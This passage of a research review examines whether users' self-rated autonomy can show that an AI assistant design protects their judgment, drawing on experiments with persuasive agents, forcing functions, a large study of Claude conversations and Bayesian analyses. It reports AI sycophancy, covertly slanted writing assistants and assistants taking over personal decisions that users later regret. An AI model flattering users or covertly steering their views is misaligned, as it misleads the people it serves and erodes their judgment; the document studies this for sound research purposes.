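These results do not rule out an effect of the tutorial on people's sense of autonomy. Judging by the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.1 to 0.5 points. The upper end is about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a fair-sized effect.

Even if everyone's rating had been accurate, the average would have barely moved. Suppose people who gave in to an agent rate their autonomy one point lower than people who did not. The tutorial reduced the share who gave in by 11 percentage points, so it would raise the average rating by only 0.11 points. Fan and colleagues would have needed more than 4,000 participants to detect such a small difference reliably.

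A third difficulty is the ceiling effect, which occurs when so many people score near the top of a scale that their scores have little room to rise. The video group gave an average rating of 6.15 out of 7 after dealing with the agent that wanted money for no cause, so more than half of them must have chosen 6 or 7. Someone who would answer 7 without the tutorial can't give a higher answer with it, even if it makes them more independent. People who were slightly influenced may also choose 7, as may people who weren't influenced at all.

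When most people already rate their autonomy near the top of the scale, a null result is weak evidence that a protective measure fails to help. It can be better evidence that the measure doesn't make people feel less free, because ratings have plenty of room to fall. This still requires a large enough sample, and self-reports would not reveal a loss of independence that people don't notice.

The ceiling can't fully explain the result in this trial. In the hotel scenario, the video group averaged 5.11, almost two points below the maximum. The tutorial group scored 0.42 points higher, but this could be due to chance. In the charity scenario, scores also had room to rise, but the averages were practically identical. Researchers could show how serious the ceiling problem is by reporting how many people in each group chose the top answer. They could also use statements that are harder to agree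 with completely, such as "Nothing the agent said affected my choice."

### Why people with higher ratings resisted more

The agents persuaded fewer of the people who rated their autonomy highly, even after Fan and colleagues adjusted for the tutorial, the scenario and people's backgrounds. This seems to support the autonomy rating. It also counts against the suggestion in the older research on attitude change that people who feel freest might shift the most, though perhaps only when an agent openly asks for something.

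People may have known whether the agent had swayed them. Two of the agents made an explicit request, and participants gave their ratings soon after deciding, so the conditions for judging this were fairly good. However, Fan and colleagues counted everyone who paid or chose a featured hotel as persuaded, and they had no group that decided without an agent. A regular donor who would have given anyway counts as persuaded, but could truthfully claim to have used their own judgment. The ratings in the tutorial trial are therefore linked to whether people did what the agent wanted, which isn't the same as how much the agent changed their decision. Orchinik and Rand, by contrast, measured how far each person's attitudes moved by asking about them before and after the conversation.

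Resisting the agent could also have produced the feeling of autonomy. Someone who has just refused to pay can infer from the refusal that they used their own judgment, much as self-perception theory predicts. P7 reasoned in a similar way after rejecting some of the writing assistant's suggestions. If so, the rating adds little to what researchers can learn from whether the person paid. The wording of the statement makes this explanation quite plausible, because a refusal is the most obvious evidence that a person's own judgment prevailed over the agent's influence.

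A stable trait, such as stubbornness or scepticism, could also lead people both to turn down most requests and to say that they always decide for themselves, whatever the agent does. Fan and colleagues adjusted for education, earlier trust in AI, experience with persuasion and other factors, but not for traits like these.

Further experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could first ask people to rate their autonomy in an unrelated task. If those ratings predicted resistance just as well, a stable trait would be the likely cause. Researchers could also ask a random half of participants for the rating just before the decision, so that they could not base it on having refused. To test whether people perceive the influence accurately, researchers could randomise the agent's recommendation over several decisions, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did, and check whether autonomy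 ratings fall when the agent has more effect.

Even if the ratings are accurate, the link comes from comparing different people, so a design that raises people's ratings might not make them harder to persuade.

### An assistant that recommends and one that gives feedback

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, changed what the assistant does rather than training users. They had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, manage a simulated portfolio of investment funds with each of two assistants, in random order. With one, users pressed a button to get recommendations of funds to buy or sell. The other extended users' own reasoning. Users first wrote down what they planned to do and why, and the assistant returned their text with comments on points they might have missed, such as overlaps between funds.

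| Measure | Assistant that recommends | Assistant that extends the user's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trades linked to the assistant | 45% | 23% |
| Said it interfered with their decision-making | 24% | 19% |
| Average effort, out of 100 | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Would use such an assistant | 86% | 76% |
| Found it helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Felt confident before seeing how their portfolio performed | 86% | 67% |
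| Felt satisfied afterwards | 43% | 67% |

The figures in the first row measure different things, so they don't clearly show a difference in influence. For the assistant that recommends, Reicherts and colleagues counted trades that matched its recommendations. This includes trades that people would have made anyway, and one participant had already thought of most of what the assistant recommended. For the other assistant, they counted trades missing from the user's written plan, which includes changes of mind that had nothing to do with the assistant's comments.

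The rest of the table is also uncertain because the study had only 21 participants. Reported interference differed by one person (five compared with four), and willingness to use the assistants differed by two (18 compared with 16). Eleven people preferred the assistant that recommends, and 10 preferred the other. Reicherts and colleagues treat the study as exploratory and did not test whether any of the differences could be due to chance.

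Even taken at face value, the ratings are mixed. People were more willing to use the assistant that recommends and reported more confidence with it, but they rated the one that extends the user's reasoning as more helpful and were later more satisfied with it. The behavioural results are also inconclusive. With the second assistant, people spent twice as long on the task and looked at about 20 of the 31 available funds, compared with 13, which suggests that they did more of the work themselves. But their portfolios improved by about the same amount with both assistants. People added slightly more countries with the second and spread their investments slightly more evenly across industries with the first.

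Participants saw risks in both approaches. One followed the recommendations "without thinking too much about it". Another worried about becoming overconfident when an assistant confirmed what they already thought. Reicherts and colleagues also asked people to rate each decision on a slider from "fully made by AI" to "fully made by myself". This is close to a rating of perceived autonomy, but they do not report the answers. They say they omitted ratings that did not differ meaningfully between the assistants, so the slider probably showed little difference.

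### Designs that people like and designs that help them catch errors

Research from before today's chatbots gives clearer examples of ratings that conflict with behaviour. The researchers used tasks with correct answers and had a simulated AI make deliberate mistakes, so they could measure overreliance, or following an AI's advice when it is wrong.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI gave an answer and explained it either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the lists, and most also trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the lists.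 A repeat of the experiment gave the same main results.

Preferences also depended on the task. When a separate group of 183 people had to predict the AI's answer rather than give their own, 62% preferred the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that ratings of trust and preference should only supplement measures of performance.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think before they accept advice. The 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

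When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs helped, but people with no AI did much better, picking the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The ratings only partly support this. Average trust was 3.91 out of 5 with the ordinary designs and 3.72 with the forcing designs, and average desire to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62 respectively. Both differences could be due to chance, although people reliably rated the forcing designs as more complex. The main evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People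 who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, which could reflect differences between people rather than between designs.

The conflict between people's ratings and their performance was clearest among those who enjoy effortful thinking. With the forcing designs, they accepted the AI's wrong ingredient suggestions 57% of the time instead of 77%. But they trusted and liked these designs less, so a company that relied on their ratings would have dropped the designs that helped them.

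A newer trial suggests that a protective design doesn't have to feel harder to use. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and a third did both. A control group only clicked to continue.

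People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who did the what-if exercise missed the most. The difference between these two groups was reliable, but neither differed reliably from the control group. Overall effort was similar in all four groups. People found the two exercises together more helpful than either one alone, even though those who only looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors. The groups did not differ reliably in how much critical thinking they reported. Ghosh and colleagues also say that users found the what-if exercise more helpful than looking for assumptions, but that difference could be due to chance.

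A second analysis in the same paper seems to contradict the first. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions is linked to less accurate feedback than the control group gave. However, the model's ranking of all four groups is the exact reverse of the raw results. The model also makes the tasks with errors look easier than the others, although people did worse on them. The researchers may have accidentally swapped right and wrong answers in the model. If so, the model shows that people who did the assumptions exercise gave more accurate feedback than the control group. Until someone checks this, it remains uncertain whether the exercise is better than no exercise.

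The poor result for the what-if exercise also raises the possibility that some forcing functions do harm. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles that language models play in decisions, cites research suggesting that forcing functions can worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

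## Approval and regret among users of a deployed assistant

Participants in these trials rarely had to live with their decisions, but people who use an assistant in their own lives do, and some return to tell it how things turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost judgment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a widely used AI assistant, and checked how users rated the conversations that showed them. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

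### Potential and actual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic (not true to their own values), or their actions conflict with those values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. A conversation is disempowering if it moves the user in any of these directions.

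Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest. The person might also be short of time and ask the AI to write their public comment, which then misstates their position.

This definition requires more than measured influence, because a change in someone's views counts as disempowering only if it took them further from the truth or from their own values. Deferring to an AI also counts only if it has one of these effects.

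A transcript seldom reveals what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient sees as their own interest. A conversation with an AI has this potential when the AI endorses doubtful beliefs, or when the user hands over moral judgments or personal decisions. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the user gave some sign of it, such as expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

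### How common it was

The conversations came from a single week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights), an Anthropic tool in which language models read the conversations and people see only summaries and totals. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for disempowerment in the remaining 110,233 conversations from "none" to "severe". If it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs of actual disempowerment.

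| What is distorted | Moderate or severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 210 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | about 1 in 190 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | about 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates for severe potential come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with under 1% in conversations about software.

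Sharma and colleagues think the last column probably understates the problem, since many users who regret following the AI's advice never return to say so. But classification errors could inflate these figures. Opus's ratings of disempowerment potential matched one person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The researchers had only a handful of examples for checking how well it identified signs of actual disempowerment. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential for distorted actions, and Opus flagged actual signs in about 270. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 13,000, errors would make up about half of those cases.

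Opus also had to judge from the conversation alone whether a user's beliefs were false. This is fairly easy when a user claims to be a prophet, but much harder when they say their partner is manipulative.

### What users approved of

Claude users can rate a reply thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classification on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential, whether it concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. If users had noticed a threat to their judgment and disliked it, they should have rated these conversations lower than average.

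Part of the gap may come from timing. The share of positive ratings across all conversations rose from about 74% in late 2024 to about 84% a year later, and the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also grew. Conversations with potential therefore came disproportionately from months when users rated all conversations more highly. But timing would explain only about four percentage points of the gap even if all the conversations with potential had come from the best-rated months, when 83.7% of ratings were positive.

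When there were signs of actual disempowerment, approval fell well below average for distorted actions and value judgments but stayed above average for distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can come to hold false beliefs without realising it.

That is plausible, but the result partly follows from how the researchers identified these cases. Regret was one of the main signs of a distorted action, and the researchers gave the classifier only the part of the conversation before the rated reply. Many of these users had therefore already complained when they gave their rating, so their disapproval is unsurprising. The signs of distorted beliefs included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and grateful users tend to give good ratings. The figure for value judgments is the weakest of the three because the researchers never found a confirmed example on which to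 test that classifier.

A thumbs up is a general rating of the AI, not a report of perceived autonomy. Someone can approve of a well-written message while knowing that the AI made all the decisions. Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may have had an unusually good or bad experience. Without a control group, we also can't tell how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

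### Wanting to defer

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The conversations give this some support, since users typically asked for the scripts and verdicts they received, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom objected to the answers. Anthropic's summary describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. Handing over a personal decision itself counts as potential for a distorted action, so some of these users may simply have got the help they wanted.

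Such deference can be harmless, as an invented conversation from a separate part of the study shows. A user with a report due that day hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best, and asks what sounds more doable. The researchers' grading model classed the first reply as supporting disempowerment. A preference model, which AI companies use in training to predict which replies people will like, scored the first reply much higher (0.84 compared with −0.14). A tired and hungry person could reasonably prefer that reply too.

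The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, and it isn't typical. Across 360 invented conversations designed to prompt an assistant to take over, choosing replies by the preference model's score did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

Users may have given favorable ratings because they wanted to defer, but that doesn't show that deferring was wise. A user who wants to be told when to eat lunch and one who wants to be told whether to leave a marriage may both give a thumbs up. The ratings don't distinguish delegation that users would still be happy with a month later from delegation they would regret.

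### Experiments on flattering AI

Random assignment can show whether people approve of an assistant because it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Half talked to an AI instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and the other half talked to one instructed to treat it as unjustified.

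After eight rounds of conversation, people who talked to the flattering AI were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the AI's replies about half a point higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Participants also wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to search these reflections for descriptions of the AI as objective or unbiased. It found them in 7% of the reflections on the flattering AI and 8% of those on the critical one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that people did not readily recognise the flattery as bias, but the evidence is weak because nobody asked them about objectivity and more than 90% of the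 reflections didn't mention it. The critical AI was also biased, since its instructions had fixed its verdict in advance, so people who called either AI objective were mistaken.

The lack of a neutral AI also affects the other results. People may have preferred the flattering AI partly because the alternative kept telling them they were wrong, and some of the difference in their judgments may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design.

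The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title adds an experiment with 801 people, who read advice about an imagined conflict. Some were told that a person had written the advice and others that it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but flattery shifted their judgments about as much as it shifted the others'. People can therefore rate advice lower without being less influenced by it. Flattery had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. But they judged its objectivity after reading the advice, so some may have called it objective because it had already convinced them.

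*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with three other versions of the same model, created through instructions: one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, one that was mildly sycophantic and one that was strongly so. Naveed and Fain first tested each version on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

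| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Opinion ratings changed | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because that version already agreed with users so often.

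Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of policy, so the raters never saw the factual errors. The results therefore don't mean that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and the design can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. But a company that chose between these versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the one that best withstood pressure to give a wrong answer.

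The ratings were also a poor guide to influence. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, although they liked one less than the others. But this count leaves out the direction of the changes. Compared with the ordinary version, the accuracy-first version moved people 0.36 points further toward disagreeing with the policy statements.

### Regret after the conversation

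The Claude records include how people felt after they acted, which none of these experiments measured. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, mostly to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many of these users came back to the same conversation upset, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A model wrote the summary of these cases, and its quotations illustrate what users said but may not be their exact words.

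"It wasn't me" is better evidence of who decided than a thumbs up, because the user is disowning the message, not just complaining about its quality. But in many of these cases, the other person had also rejected or blocked the user, who might have been proud of the same words after a warm reply. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and without knowing how often, we can't say how much of the regret is due to Claude.

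A lack of regret is just as hard to interpret. In another group of about 50 cases, users had adopted what Opus judged to be conspiracy theories or other false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most still held the beliefs, so they would have had no reason to regret acting on them.

A user can sincerely approve of a message at the end of a conversation and regret it the next day, because they have different information each time. At first, they know that the message is fluent and that a stressful task is over. By the next day, they know how the other person reacted, and perhaps how it feels to be held to words they wouldn't have chosen. The investors who tested two kinds of assistant similarly rated one higher before they saw their results and the other higher afterwards.

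The best time to ask users about a decision depends on the question. People can best report what influenced them soon after they decide. Later, a user who has come to hate a message may wrongly remember having had doubts when they sent it. But people can better judge whether they stand by a decision after some time away from the assistant. Researchers could ask for that judgment the next day, before the other person has replied, to keep it separate from disappointment with the reply.

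## When moving toward the AI's view is compatible with deciding for yourself

A person who hears a good argument and changes their mind has used their judgment. P16, who found the assistant's suggestions helpful, may have finished the essay with a better-informed view of social media. If that happened to everyone in an experiment, the researchers would measure a large influence even though nobody's judgment had suffered. So a shift in people's views doesn't by itself show that they stopped deciding for themselves. The further evidence needed depends partly on what deciding for yourself means, which philosophers have debated since the 1970s.

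### Whose opinion is it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements for autonomy into competency conditions, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether a person's desires and values are their own. Most adults who write an essay for a study are competent enough, so a biased assistant mainly raises doubts about authenticity. For example, if a writer was neutral about social media and approves of it after using the favourable assistant, is that opinion the writer's own?

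Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that people govern themselves when they endorse what moves them to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that, on this view, people have desires and also preferences about which of those desires should lead them to act. An addict who gives in to a craving is autonomous if they have no objection to it, but not if they hate it. For Frankfurt, it doesn't matter where the preferences came from. Dworkin applied the idea to beliefs as well as desires, so it can cover opinions about social media. The imagined writer passes this test if they stand behind the new opinion on reflection. P2, who noticed moving away from a neutral stance and was fine with it, seems to pass too.

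But whatever changed the opinion may also have changed the person's reflection on it. A hypnotist could implant both a desire and approval of it. Checking the approval against a still higher preference doesn't help, since the hypnotist could have implanted that too. Dworkin (1981) therefore added in *The Concept of Autonomy* that the process of endorsement must meet certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes Dworkin's wording, which excludes influences that make the process "in some way alien to the individual". The requirement is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a biased writing assistant is an alien influence or just a source of arguments.

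Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, offers a more specific test. No one creates their values from nothing, so Christman looks at how a desire developed. As Mele (1993) summarizes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, the test requires that the person did not resist this development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

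To apply this test to the imagined writer, we would ask whether they would have objected if they had watched the whole process, including the hidden instruction to argue that social media is good. If so, the opinion isn't theirs, however sincerely they hold it now; otherwise it is. The test works poorly for people who dislike how they came to a view but still endorse it. A writer could resent the hidden instruction but check the arguments carefully and find them right. It would be odd to deny that this writer now holds the opinion independently.

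Other philosophers emphasize reasons more than endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes accounts on which people govern themselves only if their motives, or the processes behind them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do. For an opinion, this suggests testing whether the writer would have moved less if the assistant's arguments had been poor, and whether a good argument for the other side would move them back. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) describes a deep rift between theories of this kind and theories that look only at the structure of a person's attitudes or the procedure that formed them.

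The disagreement affects how well a person's own testimony can show whether they decided for themselves. If autonomy is endorsement, a writer's sincere approval of the opinion after reflection is nearly enough to show that they did. If autonomy requires responding to reasons, the writer could approve and still be wrong about having decided independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on some accounts, people can even be mistaken about whether they are really reasoning.

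### Influence that people can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons that the person can examine. People who know about an influence can take it into account, and it becomes part of how they explain their decision to themselves.

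Susser and colleagues think manipulation is harmful even when it leads people toward their own goals, because it harms the process of deciding. The study of Claude conversations instead defined disempowerment by whether people end up further from the truth or from their own values.

The co-writing assistants come close to this definition of manipulation. Writers could see every suggestion but not the instruction behind it, and they had no easy way to discover that instruction. It's less clear that the assistants exploited a weakness, unless trusting a writing tool counts as one. A commercial assistant might also acquire a slant that nobody intended. The definition wouldn't cover that case, although users would be in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a proposal by Michael Klenk that would cover some of these cases. Klenk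 holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to those people. Intent matters when we decide whom to blame, but it makes little difference to whether users still judged for themselves.

Critics of the hidden-influence view point out that many familiar forms of manipulation are obvious. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging or its purpose, and most people notice a guilt trip. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that such counterexamples badly weakened the view. Susser and colleagues reply that people who use guilt or temptation openly have usually tried to hide it and failed, but that doesn't fit the nagging teenager very well. If the critics are right, an assistant that openly wears people down could still be manipulative, and disclosing the influence would not change that.

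Klenk and Hancock's *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) raises a different objection, that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. In their example, Cordula uses an app that helps people question social expectations and live by their own goals. She drops several old friends to train for a triathlon, and fully endorses the change. She responds well to reasons, but the app seems to have an overpowering and illegitimate influence on her life.

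The example relies on the reader's intuition that the app manipulates Cordula, and someone could reply that an app which openly does what she asked isn't manipulating her. But Klenk and Hancock's practical conclusion doesn't depend on the example. They say that calling a technology manipulative doesn't prove it reduces autonomy, and that proving this takes empirical evidence. They recommend studying the experiences that lead people to feel technology has compromised their autonomy. Such studies would miss anyone who lost some autonomy without feeling it.

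### A careful reasoner with one-sided evidence

The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons. They can do this without stopping people from reasoning, for example by controlling which arguments people see.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that social media does more good than harm, and then reads a batch of arguments that it does. Bayes' rule gives the opinion they should now hold:

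*New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the person is to see this batch if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a fair source would produce a favourable batch two thirds of the time if the claim is true and one third of the time if it is false. The ratio is then 2. If a source would produce a favourable batch either way, the ratio is 1.

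| What the reader believes about the source | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| It gives a fair sample of the arguments | 2 | 67% |
| It is equally likely to be fair or one-sided | 1.25 | 56% |
| It would only ever show this side | 1 | 50% |

In the middle row, the chance of a favourable batch is 5/6 if the claim is true and 2/3 if it is false, so the ratio is 1.25.

A reader who wrongly takes a one-sided source to be fair will move to 67%. They have done the calculation correctly and may have read every argument with care, but they have a false belief about how the arguments were selected. More evidence makes the error worse, since five favourable batches would take this reader to 97%. A reader who starts out unsure whether the source is fair would be at only 53% after five batches, slightly lower than after one, because an unbroken run of favourable arguments is a sign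 that the source is one-sided.

The 50% in the last row is based on the assumption that the reader learns nothing else from the arguments, which is often untrue. Readers can check some facts for themselves regardless of who selected them, so a known advocate can still give people good reason to change their minds. If an advocate trying hard can produce only weak arguments, the reader has some reason to move the other way. So someone who learns that an assistant is biased doesn't always have to return to their old opinion.

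### An assistant that agrees with everyone

The assistants in the writing experiments argued for a side that the researchers had chosen, whereas a flattering AI takes the user's side. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically how this can mislead even a perfect Bayesian reasoner. After seeing some initial evidence, the reasoner settles on a hypothesis and tells a chatbot. A fair chatbot ignores the hypothesis and returns examples from the real world, so the reasoner gets closer to the truth over time. A flattering one returns examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. If the reasoner takes these for a fair sample, they grow more confident in the hypothesis whether or not it is true.

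Across many such reasoners, the average opinion doesn't change. Writing *h* for a hypothesis, *d₀* for the initial evidence and *d₁* for the chatbot's example:

*Average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)*

This holds because the examples, across everyone, turn up exactly as often as the reasoners' initial beliefs would predict, and evidence that matches expectations doesn't move beliefs on average. In the social media example, suppose 100 people each start out 50% confident that social media does more good than harm. Half tell the chatbot that it does, and half tell it the reverse. The first group will tend to move up and the second down, so the average stays at 50%.

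An experiment that compared only average opinions could find no influence from a flattering assistant, even if the assistant had made everyone too sure of themselves. A shift in the average is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of judgment.

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 people using a classic puzzle from the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people would guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated their hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied a new sequence between rounds.

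| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary behaviour, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People with the ordinary chatbot found the rule about one-fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and ended up more confident. In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking, 11.8% found the rule. The flattering chatbots could mislead people without giving them any false examples. For example, the sequence 8, 10, 12 fits the rule, but it can't show someone who guessed "increases by 2" that the guess is wrong.

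The comparison with random sequences was exploratory. More people in the random-sequence group failed to give a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the group whose hypotheses the chatbot confirmed), but too few to explain such a large gap in discovery. The difference between confirming and contradicting people's hypotheses was much less certain and could be due to chance. Contradiction lowered people's confidence but didn't reliably help them find the rule, perhaps because a chatbot that always disagrees also selects its examples. The puzzle was abstract and had low stakes, so the results may not carry over to political or personal beliefs. They still fit the theory's main prediction that a selected sample can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

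### What a counterbalanced stance adds

Researchers can test whether a biased assistant's users simply learned the truth by randomly assigning which side the assistant favours. If people move toward whichever side their assistant was assigned, the truth of one side can't explain both movements. In the 2023 experiment, the favourable and critical assistants moved survey answers by similar amounts in opposite directions. Participants' opinions therefore depended partly on a random assignment that had nothing to do with the merits of social media.

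One-sided information can still explain both movements. Suppose two readers start at 50% and each trusts their source. A favourable batch moves one to 67%, and an equally strong critical batch moves the other to 33%. They can't both have moved closer to the truth, but both reasoned correctly from what they believed about their sources. Similarly, jurors who had heard only the prosecution would tend to disagree with jurors who had heard only the defence, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't think for themselves. The fault would lie in how the trial was run, because the jurors heard one side and were allowed to believe they had heard both.

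### When a shift counts against a design

A shift toward the AI's view would be evidence of lost judgment if people didn't know how the assistant selected its arguments. Most people in the writing studies called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that many didn't know. Researchers could ask participants more directly whether the assistant would ever have argued for the other side. They could also tell a random half of the participants how it chose its suggestions. If those participants moved less than the others, part of the original shift depended on ignorance. This would count against the assistant's design even if nobody had reasoned badly.

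Ignorance of the assistant's bias may not explain the shift in the writing experiments, since warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift. The arguments may have been good enough to justify the change, or people may have been responding to something other than the arguments. Researchers could test this by having the assistant argue the same side with arguments of varying quality. If weak arguments moved people as far as strong ones, people would not be changing their opinions in response to reasons.

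Existing studies offer some evidence of this kind. In the meal experiment, people who saw an AI's wrong suggestion found the right ingredient far less often than people working alone, so presumably many of them could have found it themselves but followed the AI instead. The evidence from writing is less clear. The assistant may have shifted people's views more than a fixed list of its arguments did because people paid more attention to its suggestions. That wouldn't count against their judgment, since paying close attention to an argument is a good way to be persuaded by it.

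The remaining test, which follows Christman's idea most closely, is whether people reject the influence once they know about it. After the task, researchers could explain exactly how the assistant worked, ask people whether they accept having formed their opinion that way, and let them reconsider. Someone who understands the process, reviews arguments from both sides and keeps the new opinion has good reason to call it their own.

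Accepting the assistant's influence is weaker evidence that people decided for themselves if they accept it straight away. They may have forgotten their earlier opinion, or may defend the new one because they have just argued for it, as people did in the experiments with falsified survey answers. Rejection is more informative, especially if the opinion doesn't move back. If people object to the influence but still hold views closer to the assistant's than they would have held without it, the assistant is influencing them against their wishes. To estimate that difference, researchers could give all participants the same explanation of how the assistant works, ask whether they would accept its influence, and then randomly assign them to use it or to a control group.

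## Why an autonomy score cannot validate a design, and what could

Experiments like these take weeks and need hundreds of people, whereas a questionnaire takes a few minutes. A team that has redesigned an assistant to protect users' judgment may therefore just ask users how free they felt and treat a high average as evidence that the design works. This is reasonable only if the score has enough validity, meaning that it reflects what the team wants to measure well enough. Perceived-autonomy scales are valid for some purposes, but not for testing whether a design protects users' judgment.

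### The argument

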